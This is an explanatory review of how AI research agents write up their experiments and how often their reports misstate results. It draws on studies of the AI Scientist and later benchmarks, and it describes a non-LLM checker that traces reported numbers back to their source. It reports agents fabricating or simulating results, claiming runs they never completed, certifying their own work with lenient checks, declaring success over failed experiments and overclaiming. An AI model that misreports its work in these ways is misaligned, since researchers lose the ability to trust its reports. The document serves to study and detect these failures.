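# How Language-Model Research Agents Interpret and Report Their Own Experimental Results

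## How a research agent turns experiments into a report

A research agent is a language model given tools and a working loop so that it can plan, run and write up experiments with little human help. The model only produces text. The software around it, called the scaffold, supplies prompts, runs the commands the model writes, stores a memory of earlier steps and sets the order of the work. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) count a system as a research agent if it, rather than a person, picks the next action within at least one stage of research. Many such agents study machine learning, where an experiment is a computer program and needs no laboratory.

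Automated research is older than language models. Two decades ago, the "Robot Scientist" program ran a loop of hypothesis, experiment and interpretation in yeast genomics. It recorded its hypotheses in a machine-readable form, along with their provenance (the link from each claim to the run that produced it), so that anyone could audit them. Language-model agents write conference-style papers, which often omit this link. Of the 24 runnable systems that Ding and colleagues examined, 83% had public code, but only 38% included the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run.

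The AI Scientist, which the Tokyo start-up Sakana AI built with researchers at Oxford and the University of British Columbia, drew more attention to such agents than any other system. *The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu et al., August 2024) presented it as a pipeline that turns an idea into a reviewed paper for less than $15. *The more you automate, the less you see* divides the work of such systems into hypothesis generation, experiment execution, paper writing and peer review. Of the seven systems in its table, only the first AI Scientist covers all four. The models inside it are now several generations old, so its error rates are out of date. But its makers published the papers, run files, logs and a frank list of what went wrong, and the loop is easy to follow.

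### One experiment through the loop

"Adaptive Dual-Scale Denoising", one of the papers the system wrote using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, is about diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into samples that resemble their training data. The training data here were points on a plane that form simple shapes, such as two crescent moons or a dinosaur.

People start the loop by supplying a template, which contains a small working program that trains a baseline model and a script that plots the results. The model proposes hypotheses, scores each one for interest, feasibility and novelty, and searches a database of papers for anything too similar. In the sixth round, it suggested splitting the network into two branches, one for the overall shape and one for local detail, with a learned weight between them. The model also decides how to measure success before any result exists. Here it chose an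 estimate of the KL divergence, which measures how far the generated points depart from the real distribution, so lower is better.

Next it edits the code using a coding assistant called Aider. If the program crashes or runs too long, the scaffold sends back the error and the model tries again, up to four times. The scaffold can detect a crash, but the model has to judge whether code that runs also tests the stated idea. In the dual-scale experiment, the model got this slightly wrong. The local branch was supposed to work on an enlarged version of the input, but the code used only the first two dimensions of that version. The enlargement therefore had no effect, and the experiment finished without an error message.

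A run is one execution with its settings, random seed and output file. Ordinary software trains the network, calculates the KL divergence and saves it. The code, logs, data and result files that remain are the run's artifacts. They record what happened, though the language model may have rewritten the code that determines what gets measured.

After each experiment, the scaffold gives the model the results and prompts it to write notes in the style of a laboratory journal. In these notes, the model interprets the results for the first time. It then uses the notes to plan the next experiment, up to five times, so a misreading can also affect later experiments. After the last experiment, the model edits the plotting script and writes a description of each figure. The 2024 system could not view images, so it described its figures without seeing them.

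The model writes the draft section by section from these notes and plots, and decides which results matter, how to compare them and what to conclude from them. It is prompted to use only real results, and its context still includes the history of its work. But the automatic checks that Lu and colleagues describe at this stage cover formatting and references, and none compares the text of the draft with the result files.

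In the last step, an LLM judge, a language model that grades another system's work, reviews the paper. It receives the manuscript without the artifacts, scores it by the guidelines of a large machine-learning conference and recommends acceptance or rejection. It gave the dual-scale paper 5 out of 10 and recommended rejection, citing thin theory, heavy computing requirements and simple datasets. It asked for more detail about the enlargement step but did not find the error.

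*Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) describes a later version of the system that needs no template and adds judgments earlier in the process. The system builds a tree of experiments in four stages: a first working version, tuning, the main research, and ablations, which remove or vary one component at a time to see what it contributes. A model chooses which branches to extend based on the scores, how training went, and the quality of the plots. Another model inspects the figures and can send an experiment back as faulty. At the end of each stage, a model picks the most promising experiment as the starting point for the next stage. Before drafting starts, these choices have already determined which results could appear in the paper.

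### Five errors and why one check cannot find them all

Suppose an agent tests whether a new training schedule makes an image classifier more accurate. Its report can go wrong in at least five ways.

| Error | Definition | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | Reporting a number or an experiment that nothing in the artifacts produced | The report gives 74.5% accuracy on a second image collection. No run ever loaded that collection. |
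| Misattribution | Reporting a number that exists in the artifacts but belongs to a different experiment, metric or run | The report gives 84.0% as the accuracy on new images. In the log, 84.0% is the accuracy on the training images. |
| Overclaiming | Drawing a conclusion wider or stronger than the experiment supports | A gain of 0.2 points on one small collection becomes "a better way to train neural networks". |
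| Selective reporting | Showing the favourable runs or analyses without saying how many others the agent tried | The agent tries twelve versions of the schedule and reports the one that won. |
| Buried null result | Omitting or obscuring an experiment that found no detectable effect | The main comparison finds no difference. The abstract leads with a slightly shorter training time, and the null result gets half a sentence near the end. |

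A reader can detect a fabricated number by searching the artifacts and not finding it. A misattributed number will turn up in that search, so the reader has to trace it to its run and metric. Neither check catches overclaiming, since every figure behind the conclusion may be correct; the reader has to compare the conclusion with the design of the experiment. Detecting selective reporting requires counting the attempts in the trajectory, the full record of the agent's messages, tool calls, code, logs and files, because even a perfect audit of the winning run won't reveal the others. To find a buried null result, the reader needs the original plan, which shows what the agent set out to compare.

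### What the makers found

Lu and colleagues checked the dual-scale paper against its logs. The numbers in its main table matched exactly, and the system had correctly rounded long decimals to three places. It had also correctly calculated that the KL divergence on the dinosaur data fell by 12.8%, from 0.989 to 0.862. But for the moons data, the paper reported a "3.3% improvement (from 0.090 to 0.093)". The size of the change is right, but lower is better, so the score had become 3.3% worse. Searching for invented numbers or tracing the figures to the right run would not have caught the mistaken word "improvement", because both figures were real and in the right place.

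The same paper named V100 graphics processors as its hardware, but the experiments had run on H100s, and the model had no information about which were used. More serious fabrication than this followed from an early prompt that told the system always to include confidence intervals and ablation studies. When the agent had not run any ablations, it sometimes invented the whole table. Lu and colleagues changed the prompt to allow only results that the system had directly observed. They say this solved the problem, although invented details such as hardware kept appearing. The case suggests that demanding a complete-looking paper can itself cause fabrication.

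Lu and colleagues also list problems with comparisons. The system had trouble telling which of two numbers was larger. After changing a metric, it sometimes compared the new value with the baseline as if the two were on the same scale. In some language-modelling experiments, its code leaked information about the words the model was supposed to predict, which lowered the error score and looked like progress. Its budget was often too small for fair controls. One of its papers reported strong results for a new "style adapter", but Lu and colleagues suspect the gain may have come simply from making the network bigger.

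The dual-scale paper did disclose that the new method took more computing time. It also avoided selective reporting by presenting every experiment the agent had run, which is unusual in a human paper. Still, Lu and colleagues advised readers not to take the scientific content of the agent's papers at face value and to treat them as hints worth following up.

The *Nature* article of March 2026 added a test with human reviewers. With the organisers' consent, the team submitted three papers from the template-free version to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. One received scores of 6, 7 and 6, above the average threshold for acceptance, and the team withdrew it as planned. The other two did not meet the threshold. The workshop accepted about 70% of submissions.

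The successful paper openly reported a null result. The agent had added a term to the training objective to help a network combine familiar parts in new ways, but it did not help. This is good evidence that an agent can write up a failed idea as a failure, though the workshop had asked for such results and the prompt named its theme. People selected this one paper from 8 experimental attempts and 24 write-ups, but did not edit the text. When the team later inspected the code, it found that about 57% of the test examples also occurred in the training data, which weakens any conclusion about new combinations. The workshop reviewers mainly criticized the paper's motivation, its use of a single type of network and its narrow range of tasks.

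In the same article, Lu and colleagues found that paper quality rose steadily with newer underlying models. They measured quality with an automated reviewer that scores the finished manuscript, so the trend does not show that the numbers in the papers became more reliable. The researchers still listed incorrect implementations and several kinds of hallucination among the common failures, and warned that confident errors might persist and keep people from relying on the output.

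### An outside evaluation

In early 2025, Beel, Kan and Baumgart independently tested the 2024 version of the AI Scientist in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*. They chose a subject from their own field, recommender systems that use less energy. A third-year undergraduate set up the system with GPT-4o. The template trained a simple recommendation algorithm on MovieLens-100k, a standard set of film ratings, and measured its prediction error. The researchers supplied two seed ideas, and the system generated ten more.

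Five of the twelve experiments (42%) failed because of coding errors that the agent could not repair. Lu and colleagues, who built the system, reported a similar failure rate with GPT-4o. Of the 136 ideas that passed the novelty check, 69 completed their experiments, so about half failed. These failures are the least likely to mislead a reader, because an experiment that never runs produces no paper.

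All seven experiments that ran became manuscripts, and four of these contained wrong or hallucinated numbers, affecting both settings and performance figures. None of the results sections gave confidence intervals or significance tests. In one case, the agent claimed its algorithm was energy-efficient because training time had dropped from 116 to 115 seconds and accuracy had improved. Memory use had gone up, and the manuscript did not discuss whether the one-second difference was meaningful.

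Another experiment shows how an error in the code can pass through every later step. Ordinary cross-validation splits the data into a fixed number of parts and repeatedly trains on some and tests on the rest. One of the seed ideas, "e-fold" cross-validation, saves energy by choosing a smaller number of parts as it goes. The agent planned to compare four values of that number but left it at 2 throughout, and it never re-ran the ordinary method for comparison. E-fold then appeared to perform better than ordinary cross-validation, although by design it can at best do about as well with less energy. The agent wrote the paper without noticing the problem. Its own reviewer rejected all seven manuscripts, mostly for sensible reasons such as the single small dataset, but according to Beel and colleagues it missed all of the most serious flaws.

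Seven manuscripts from one model, one dataset and one template are too few to estimate a general error rate, and Beel and colleagues acknowledge that the setting is narrow. They also used GPT-4o, although Lu and colleagues had found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote better papers. The evaluation is better evidence of how the errors arise than of how often current systems make them.

The agent should have rechecked its code after getting the e-fold result, because the result was impossible. An experiment corrects a belief only if the agent reads the result correctly, accepts it even when it is unwelcome, and reports it. An agent can fail at any of these steps and still produce a paper that looks finished. The checks on numbers, readings, explanations, null results, selection and review all bear on whether experiments run by AI reliably correct what the agent believed beforehand.

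## Tracing reported numbers to the runs that produced them

The first check on a number in an agent's report is whether the described run produced it. A reader traces the number from the sentence or table cell to a result file, then to the run that wrote the file, and then to that run's settings. A number that passes this check can still mislead, for instance because the agent reported only the best of twenty runs. But if any of these links is missing, the reader can't tell what the number measures, and there is little point in interpreting it.

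### Early evidence of invented results

Later studies often repeat an early figure that coding agents produce fabricated or invalid results in about 80% of cases. The figure comes from *MLR-Bench* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), which covers 201 research tasks from workshops at three large machine-learning conferences. Its scaffold carried a task from idea to proposal, experiments and finished paper, and two LLM judges scored each stage. The idea and proposal stages covered all 201 tasks, but to keep the experiments manageable, the researchers hand-picked ten tasks for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In eight of the ten, the judges found that the results came from synthetic or placeholder data instead of the planned experiment.

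The 80% figure is eight of ten cases from one agent, which ran a model from early 2025. With so small a sample, the 95% confidence interval is about 44% to 97%.

The logs are more useful than the percentage. In a case that Chen and colleagues traced in detail, the agent could not get its experiment to run, so it simulated results and based its paper on them. A human reviewer became suspicious because the R² scores, which measure how much of the variation in the data a model explains, were unrealistic. The LLM judge, which could also read the code, found the problem there. The agent took such shortcuts even when its instructions forbade fabrication, so the prompt change that Lu and colleagues found effective does not seem to work for every agent.

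Searching the files for a reported number can miss this kind of fabrication, because a script that makes up results can also save them to a result file. The reader has to open the script that wrote the file to detect it.

Reported numbers are harder to trace to runs when a reader has only the manuscript. *MLReplicate* (Gaddipati, Muhammed and colleagues, 2026) gave six research systems specifications based on eight award-winning machine-learning papers. An automated review accepted ten of the resulting manuscripts, and three human experts read each one. The experts flagged fabricated or unsupported claims in 59% of their evaluations. The rate was lowest, at 33%, for CycleResearcher, which only generates text and runs no experiments, so any new experimental result in its papers had no run behind it. The sample is small and the systems used older models such as GPT-4o, but the case shows that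 a low rate of complaints from readers is weak evidence that the experiments took place.

### Fifteen open problems and 135 papers

In the largest recent test, the judge received the complete files. For *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) worked with ten scientists, most of them from US national laboratories, in fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science. The scientists proposed fifteen unpublished follow-ups to their own papers and stated what a good follow-up would have to achieve. All the experiments run on a computer. Nine agents, built on leading models as of August 2026, each attempted all fifteen problems, producing 135 papers in total.

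Each agent worked under generous conditions, with the original paper, its code and data, ample computing power and no time limit. If it stopped early, the researchers relaunched it up to five times to review and improve its work. It also had the rules in advance, including the requirement that every number in its own paper trace to a log entry.

An LLM judge then checked each paper against a list of integrity criteria, such as whether the reported values match the recorded outputs and whether the code implements the described method. It graded every paper four times, and a criterion counted as met only if the paper met it in at least three of the four gradings. A paper had to meet every criterion to pass the integrity check. Of the 135 papers, 21 passed, but none of those also met all of the scientists' other conditions.

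| Agent | Papers that passed the integrity check (of 15) | Share of integrity criteria passed | Papers with numbers that contradict the records (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 97.8% | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 88.7% | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 90.4% | 5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 66.5% | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 65.3% | 12 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0 | 64.7% | 13 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 59.5% | 14 |
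| Kimi K3 | 0 | 57.4% | 14 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 54.4% | 11 |

Under an all-or-nothing rule, a careful paper can fail because of one error, so Lee and colleagues also counted the papers that met at least 90% of the criteria. By this measure, GPT-6 Astra passed 13 of 15, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 passed nine each. The other six agents still passed none, so isolated errors don't explain their failures.

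Most of the 114 failing papers had several faults. In 90, the paper did not match its own code. In 85, reported numbers contradicted the recorded evidence, and in 68 the agent claimed to have completed work it had never done. Less often, the agent used held-out test data during development (23 papers), drew misleading comparisons or conclusions (21), misreported the baseline method's results (15), or presented hard-coded values as experimental results (2).

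A false claim of completed work can start as a small bookkeeping mistake. Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of kernels (mathematical functions at the core of its method) at two settings, but its launch script included them at only one. The agent then wrote a program to check that every experiment had finished, using the list in the launch script instead of the original plan. The program reported 41 of 41 runs complete, although four planned runs had never started, and the agent relied on that report in its later reviews. Lee and colleagues read 64 trajectories by hand and found such lenient self-checking in 58.

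### A judge that was also a contestant

The judge was GPT-6 Astra, which also came first. Lee and colleagues chose it after grading 52 papers four times each with two candidate judges. GPT-6 Astra was more consistent, giving the same integrity verdict all four times for 86.5% of the papers, compared with 69.2% for Claude Opus 5.5. However, this consistency does not rule out a bias towards its own work.

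The researchers also compared the judge with the scientists who set the problems. The judge and the scientists agreed on all 41 points that the scientists raised about whether a paper had met its goal. This agreement is reassuring about the scientific criteria but less so about integrity, because the researchers asked the scientists about a paper's goal, weaknesses and quality, and never asked them to trace its numbers through the logs. None of the papers in this comparison came from GPT-6 Astra.

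Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, tested the judge more directly by regrading 30 of the papers with Claude Opus 5.5, using the same prompt, criteria and grading code. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 12 papers, including seven that GPT-6 Astra had failed. GPT-6 Astra had passed six, one of which Claude Opus 5.5 failed.

Both judges still ranked the groups of agents in the same order, with OpenAI's two agents first, Anthropic's four second and the three open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download) last, so GPT-6 Astra's lead does not seem to depend on it judging its own work. Claude Opus 5.5 was the more lenient judge overall and was most lenient towards Anthropic's agents, but with 30 papers that difference could easily be chance.

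Nobody asked human experts to settle the criteria on which the two judges disagreed, so it is unclear which judge was more accurate. The figure of 21 out of 135 is best read as the stricter judge's verdict. The broader finding is better supported, since even the lenient judge failed 18 of the 30.

### Invented or misplaced?

These failures are not all fabrication. Alfaqeeh and colleagues checked which criteria the papers had failed in the 540 original judgments, four for each paper. Papers most often failed the criteria that compare them with the underlying work. They failed on matching their code in 52% of cases and on tracing their numbers in 38%. They rarely failed the criteria for blatant cheating, with hard-coded values and the use of other people's code each coming up in 1% of cases.

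Many of the false statements the judge noted were close to the truth. One agent wrote that it had trained for 400 epochs (passes through the data), but the logs showed 320. Another reported ten random seeds but had run nine. A third described a term in its physical model that the final simulation never applied. Statements like these are hard to catch by reading, because the described experiment is plausible and the agent did something similar.

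Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Execution* that agents often silently reduce the dataset or the training budget when they implement a method. Some replace a component that failed to learn with a lookup table or with a function that already has the answers. The reported number then traces to a run, but that run did not test the described method, so a reader has to check the code and settings as well as the result file.

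To find out where unsupported numbers come from, Alfaqeeh and colleagues labelled 256 numbers from 18 of the papers by hand. They excluded 45 that were settings or extraction errors, and traced 158 of the remaining 211 to the right result. Another 47 were in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run, and 6 were not in the files. After the researchers weighted the sample to represent all the numbers in these papers, 81% of the unsupported numbers came from the wrong experiment, metric or run.

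Some agents took a value from their results and attributed it to the wrong quantity. One agent reported a fidelity of 0.9992 for its new quantum method, but the value belonged to the baseline. Another reported the result of a single seed as the average of three. A third paper gave 0.045 as the error of the proposed method, but in the files it was a standard deviation from a different experiment.

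Some of the six missing numbers were quoted from earlier literature, and the agent may have calculated others while writing without saving them. A reader cannot tell from the files alone whether the agent calculated a missing number or made it up, so the missing numbers are not proof of fabrication either.

Two members of the research team labelled the numbers without seeing the automatic checker's verdicts. They agreed on 94% of the 48 numbers that both labelled, after the first annotator had corrected four labels that broke the written rules. When the first annotator relabelled 20 earlier numbers, every change moved towards "wrong source", so the original labels were probably a little too favourable to the agents.

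### How an automatic check can trace a number

In the labelled samples, a plain search of the files accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore built a checker that also compares the words around each number. It uses no language model and works in five steps.

1. It extracts the numbers from the paper, leaving out whole numbers and values with a single significant digit, because these match too many things. With each number it stores the surrounding text or, in a table, the row label, column header and caption.
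2. It lists every number in the result files and logs, together with its label there. It leaves out the paper itself, the agent's notes and the code, since a number in the agent's own prose is no evidence that an experiment produced it.
3. It looks for entries that equal the reported number after rounding. A reported 8.04% matches an entry of 0.0804.
4. It scores how well the label of each matching entry fits the text in the paper. The score is the number of shared words divided by √(A × B), where A is the number of distinct words in the two contexts together and B the number in the paper's context. If the paper's context has six words, the label has four and they share three, the score is 3/√(7 × 6), or about 0.46. The best score must reach 0.12.
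5. It repeats the search with ten decoys, which are false values close to the real one. For 0.8749 they run from 0.8739 to 0.8759 in steps of two in the last digit, leaving out 0.8749 itself. The surrounding words stay the same. If any decoy scores as high as the reported number, the checker withholds its approval, because the match could be a coincidence.

The checker labels a number certified if it passes all five steps, unattributed if a match exists but fails the fourth or fifth step, and untraced if the checker finds no usable match.

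Two numbers from the labelled papers show what the extra steps add. One paper gives the entropy of a quantum system as 0.8749 bits. The search finds two matches, and the better one is 0.87487, under the label "half_chain_entropy_bits". The label fits the sentence well, with a score of 0.38, and no decoy scores as high. The checker certifies the number, and the human annotators also traced it to the right result.

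Another paper reports a result of 0.1000 for an encoder that works on raw sensor data. A plain search accepts this number because it finds the value 24 times in the files. The entry whose label fits best is a configuration setting that the agent chose before any experiment ran. That entry scores 0.11, just below the threshold, so the checker leaves the number unattributed. The annotators agreed that the value was in the files, but not as the result the sentence describes.

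The checker certified 85 of the 211 hand-labelled numbers, and 78 of those 85 (92%) were traceable. The researchers fixed the thresholds before labelling anything, which makes this result more trustworthy. On papers set aside for a final test, the checker was right about 27 of 29. The fourth step does the most to prevent misattribution. The decoys protect against invented values, cutting the share of deliberately false numbers that the checker certifies from 18.9% to 1.3%.

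In exchange, the checker certifies only about 23% of the numbers in a paper. A missing certificate is weak evidence that a number is false. An estimated 57% of the uncertified numbers in the final test were traceable, as were 72% in the earlier sample. The checker often missed them because a sentence contained several results or a log line had an uninformative label.

A language model is useful alongside the checker but is a poor replacement for it. Alfaqeeh and colleagues showed Claude Opus 5.5 the same text and file entries that the annotators had seen. It accepted 95% of the traceable numbers, far more than the checker, but also 19 of the 47 misattributed ones. Of 129 numbers that the team had not used for tuning, the checker and the model both accepted 52, and 51 of those were traceable.

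### What the decoys reveal about the four-in-five figure

The decoys also give reason to be cautious about the split between misattribution and fabrication. In a separate test with one false value for each number, 88% of the false values matched something in the agent's files, because the files contain so many numbers that almost any plausible value appears somewhere. An invented number would therefore usually have a match too, so the annotators might have labelled it "wrong source" instead of "not found".

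One of the published examples may be such a case. A paper reports that a method multiplies the number of quantum operations by 1.57, and the only match is a timing line of 1.57 seconds. The agent is unlikely to have copied its result from a timer. It may have calculated the number without saving it, or invented it.

The details of the mix-ups are better evidence that fabrication is rare than the count of 47 against 6, which is not enough by itself. A baseline's fidelity reported under the new method's name looks like a real copying error, and so does one seed's result reported in place of an average. The rarity of hard-coded results also suggests that fabrication is rare. Misattribution is clearly common in these papers, but the exact ratio of four to one is uncertain.

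### Large differences between agents

Alfaqeeh and colleagues then ran the checker on 99 of the 135 papers. Most of the others had result files too large to process. On average, the checker certified 76% of the numbers in GPT-6 Astra's papers (only four were available) and 63% in GPT-5.6 Sol's. For the other seven agents, the share was between 8% and 17%. The checker contains no model from any company, so these results are further evidence that GPT-6 Astra did not come first merely because it was the judge.

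The size of the gap is harder to interpret, because clearly labelled result files make the checker's work easier. The researchers argue that this cannot explain the difference, since the checker found about half of the traceable hand-labelled numbers both for GPT-5.6 Sol and for the other agents. But they had chosen about 40% of the hand-labelled numbers from those the checker had certified, which by itself makes the two shares more similar. Clearer file labels could therefore explain part of the gap. They also help readers verify the numbers.

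The judge, GPT-6 Astra, rated Claude Opus 5.5 almost as high on integrity as GPT-5.6 Sol, but the checker certified only 14% of Claude's numbers, even though 99% of them appear somewhere in its files. Only two or three of the judge's criteria per paper concerned tracing numbers, so it looked at only a few headline results. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suspect that Claude reports its headline numbers correctly and is less careful with the rest. They checked 14 of its uncertified numbers by hand and found that some were traceable values in crowded sentences and others appeared in no file. Fourteen numbers are too few to settle the question, but the result is a good reason to sample numbers from the body of a paper as well as from its abstract.

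Run length was not associated with passing the integrity check once the researchers controlled for agent and problem. Papers that passed took a median of 2.3 hours and those that failed took 9.2, but this was because the weaker agents ran longer.

### How often human papers get numbers wrong

Wrong numbers are also common in papers by people. Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2015), in *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*, used a program called statcheck to check 258,105 p-values from eight psychology journals. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no real effect. It can be calculated from the test statistic and the degrees of freedom, which psychologists usually print beside it, so statcheck recalculates each p-value and compares it with the printed one.

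About half of the articles with such results (49.6%) contained at least one inconsistent p-value, and 12.9% contained an error large enough to change whether a result was statistically significant. Of all p-values, 9.7% were inconsistent. A typing slip, such as 1.203 for 12.03, can cause an inconsistency. The serious errors were more common among results reported as significant (1.56%) than among those reported as non-significant (0.97%), so the errors may have tended to favour what researchers hoped to find.

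The weighted samples of Alfaqeeh and colleagues imply that roughly a quarter to a third of the results that agents reported in *Into the Unknown* lacked the right source. This rate is not directly comparable with statcheck's 9.7%, because statcheck finds only contradictions within the printed page. If a psychologist copied a p-value and its test statistic from the wrong analysis, the two would still agree and statcheck would not detect the error. A fair comparison would need the complete files behind human papers, which authors rarely publish. The psychology figures do show that ordinary carelessness can put errors into half the papers in a literature, so a wrong number in an agent's paper is not in itself a sign of deceit.

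### Keeping the trail intact while the agent works

If an agent retypes its results, it can mix them up. Alfaqeeh and colleagues recommend that agents insert values into the paper directly from clearly labelled result files. They expect this to remove most of the misattribution they saw, but they have not tested it.

Other researchers want agents to keep a better record from the start. *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2026) proposes a log that an agent can add to but not delete from. If the agent drops a result or rewrites a claim, the log still contains the earlier version and the step that changed it. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) pairs such a record with "audit agents", which search it for evidence for or against a claim. Scientists also used these agents to detect forbidden downloads from the internet.

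The best available figures on whether such tracing helps come from *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026). Its scaffold, XCIENTIST, specifies in advance which implementation, comparisons and files each stage must deliver, and links every claim to its sources. The developers audited its output on three subjects, including traffic forecasting, and measured the share of accepted claims that did not match the cited literature, the code or the experiments. XCIENTIST had a lower mismatch rate than three other systems in all nine comparisons. Even in this audit by its own developers, however, its rate ranged from 3.6% to 16.7%.

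## Checking how the agent read its logs, tables and plots

An agent can misread a number that comes from the right run. The AI Scientist, for example, called a worsened score an improvement. To check for such errors, a reader first needs to know whether the model received the result as a raw log, a summary that the agent wrote earlier, or an image of a plot.

### What each form leaves out

Raw logs and data files are the most detailed records, with values for every training step and seed, along with any warnings. But a long log may not fit in a model's context window, so an agent often reads only the end of the file or searches it for certain words, and it can miss a problem elsewhere. It is also hard to notice a pattern, such as a second peak, in a column of thousands of numbers.

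A summary file is short enough to read in full, but any averages in it hide the spread and shape of the data. A summary written as a prose report also contains the agent's first interpretation, which carries over into any later step that uses only the report.

A plot shows the shape of the data but not the exact values. A vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, has to estimate each value from the position of a line or bar against the axis.

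*Enhancing Agentic Autonomous Scientific Discovery with Vision-Language Model Capabilities* (Gandhi, Bolliet and Zubeldia, 2025) tested whether a research agent called cmbagent did better when a model judged its fits from plots rather than printed statistics. In each of ten tasks, the agent received a dataset and a standard explanation for it, and had to find out whether another explanation fitted better. The agent solved five tasks when the judge saw only statistics and seven or eight, depending on the vision model, when the judge saw plots. Without plots, the agent often overlooked a second peak or a regular pattern in the gaps between data and fit, while the average values agreed with theory. A difference of two or three tasks out of ten could be chance, but the agent missed the kind of features that averages hide.

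### Success declared over failed runs

*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes what happens when agents rely on their own summaries. Trehan and Chopra tried to take four ideas from proposal to finished paper with little human help, and three of the four attempts failed. Six agents running Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed and planned the research, evaluated the results and outlined the paper, while Claude Code wrote and ran the experiments and drafted the text.

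| Idea | Runs | Outcome | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teach game-playing agents to coordinate with unfamiliar partners | 2 | Failed while running | The agent wrote a simplified skeleton of the method and kept going back to an outdated software library. |
| Combine a planner with a learned model of an unpredictable environment | 1 | Failed at evaluation | Training was so slow that the agent replaced the planned search with a simpler method. The test was so easy that this method and the baseline both scored almost perfectly. |
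| Train a model of an environment on what a vision model perceives instead of on pixels | 1 | Failed at evaluation | The code passed on dummy rewards instead of real ones. The baseline performed 95% below published benchmarks. |
| Detect jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training) by how inconsistent the answers are | 2 | Paper accepted | The detector did not work, and the agent changed its question to why it failed. A person had to point out that some of the output was degenerate. |

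The fourth paper appeared at Agents4Science 2025, a conference that required AI systems as first authors and accepted 48 of 254 valid submissions.

Across these attempts, the models repeatedly reported success when an experiment had clearly failed. In one case, the agent presented an average error of exactly zero, a sign of a broken measurement, as a successful test of its hypothesis. Trehan and Chopra found that the models evaluated experiments by reading report files written during the run instead of the raw logs. The models picked up the encouraging headline figures and ignored the underlying failures. In the drafts, they exaggerated further by calling the work the first of its kind, and people had to tone down the claims in the final paper.

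But the evaluating agent sometimes questioned good-looking results. In the planner project, it noticed that the method's name no longer described the algorithm and that the test was too easy to provide evidence about the hypothesis. In the project with the dummy rewards, it concluded that the setup was broken and the comparison invalid. So an agent can catch serious failures in another agent's work, at least after the experiment has finished.

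Trehan and Chopra suspect that models learn this optimism from training that rewards them for pleasing people, but they did not test this. Their account of the report files comes from closely observing four projects. They did not test it by giving the same evaluator only logs in one condition and only reports in another. The account is plausible because the same thing happened in a later study, where Claude Fable 5 checked its experiments against its own faulty launch list and certified them as complete.

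A reader with access to the trajectory can check which files the agent opened before it declared success. If it opened only its own report, its verdict adds little to that report. Trehan and Chopra recommend having a program read the raw logs and metrics. If a language model does the evaluation, they recommend instructing it to use the raw output, not the summaries.

### Agents looking at their own plots

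Some scaffolds show the agent's plots to a vision-language model. Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Scientist-v2*, describe two such checks in the version of the AI Scientist that needs no template. The first takes place after each experiment:

1. The experiment saves its metrics and losses in data files.
2. A language model reads these files and the code, and writes a script that plots the results.
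3. A vision-language model looks at the plots and flags problems such as unclear labels, a missing legend or a misleading display.
4. If it flags anything, the scaffold marks the whole experiment as buggy and keeps the criticism for a later attempt at debugging. If not, the agent can build on the experiment.

The second check takes place during writing, when the scaffold takes a screenshot of each figure with its caption and collects the passages that refer to the figure. A vision-language model then checks whether the caption matches the figure, whether the labels are clear and whether the appendix repeats a figure from the main text.

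These checks did not prevent two misreadings in the paper that passed workshop review. One caption misinterpreted the validation loss, which measures error on data held back from training. Another figure contradicted the paper's claims by showing that a network with attention, a mechanism for weighting different parts of the input, clearly outperformed a plain one. Yamada and colleagues found both errors when they inspected the paper, but neither of the two peer reviews they published mentions them. Comparing the two networks' saved scores would have exposed the second error without any need to interpret an image.

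In another case, checking the plot caught a bug. Gandhi and colleagues asked cmbagent to plot how the faint radiation left over from the early universe varies across the sky. The agent's code ran but applied a scaling factor twice, so the first peak was far too high and appeared at about 900 on the horizontal axis instead of 220. A vision model rejected the plot after comparing it with a list of expected features that another model had written beforehand. A debugging agent then found the faulty line, and the corrected plot passed.

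This check worked because physicists already know what the plot should look like. On an open question, the same list could lead an agent to "correct" a real but unexpected result. The system has a second mode for open questions, in which unexpected results lead to more experiments instead of a repair. The configuration sets the mode before the run, so a reader should find out which one was used.

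### What tests on other people's figures add

A handful of cases is too few to estimate an error rate. The larger tests mostly use figures that the model did not make, so they show how models misread figures but not how often agents misread their own. Agents could make fewer errors than in these tests, because they have the code and data behind their plots, or more, because they expect a particular result.

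A model may invent details it cannot see in a figure. In *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?*, Oamen, Osei and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on SciFigBench, a collection of 250 bar charts, line plots and pie charts from research papers. In 228 figures, they blurred a label or value that a reader could not work out from the rest of the figure, then asked about it. GPT-5.2 made up an answer in 96% of cases and acknowledged the problem in 8% (a few answers did both). Gemini 3.1 Pro acknowledged it in 71%, and the other six models did so in at most 19%. The invented answers were correct at most 14% of the time.

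A model's accuracy on clear figures is a poor guide to what it will do with an illegible one. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro described clear figures almost equally well, scoring 91.6 and 90.2 out of 100. The form of the request also affects whether a model reports that a figure is hard to read. When GPT-5.2 described a blurred figure freely, it mentioned the problem 23% of the time, almost three times as often as when it had to answer a direct question.

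Oamen and colleagues also put false claims into the captions. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro followed the image instead of the caption for 89% of these claims, but Phi-4 Multimodal, the weakest model in the test, did so for only 5%. Research agents often write their own captions, and a weak vision model that checks a caption against its figure can miss errors in the caption.

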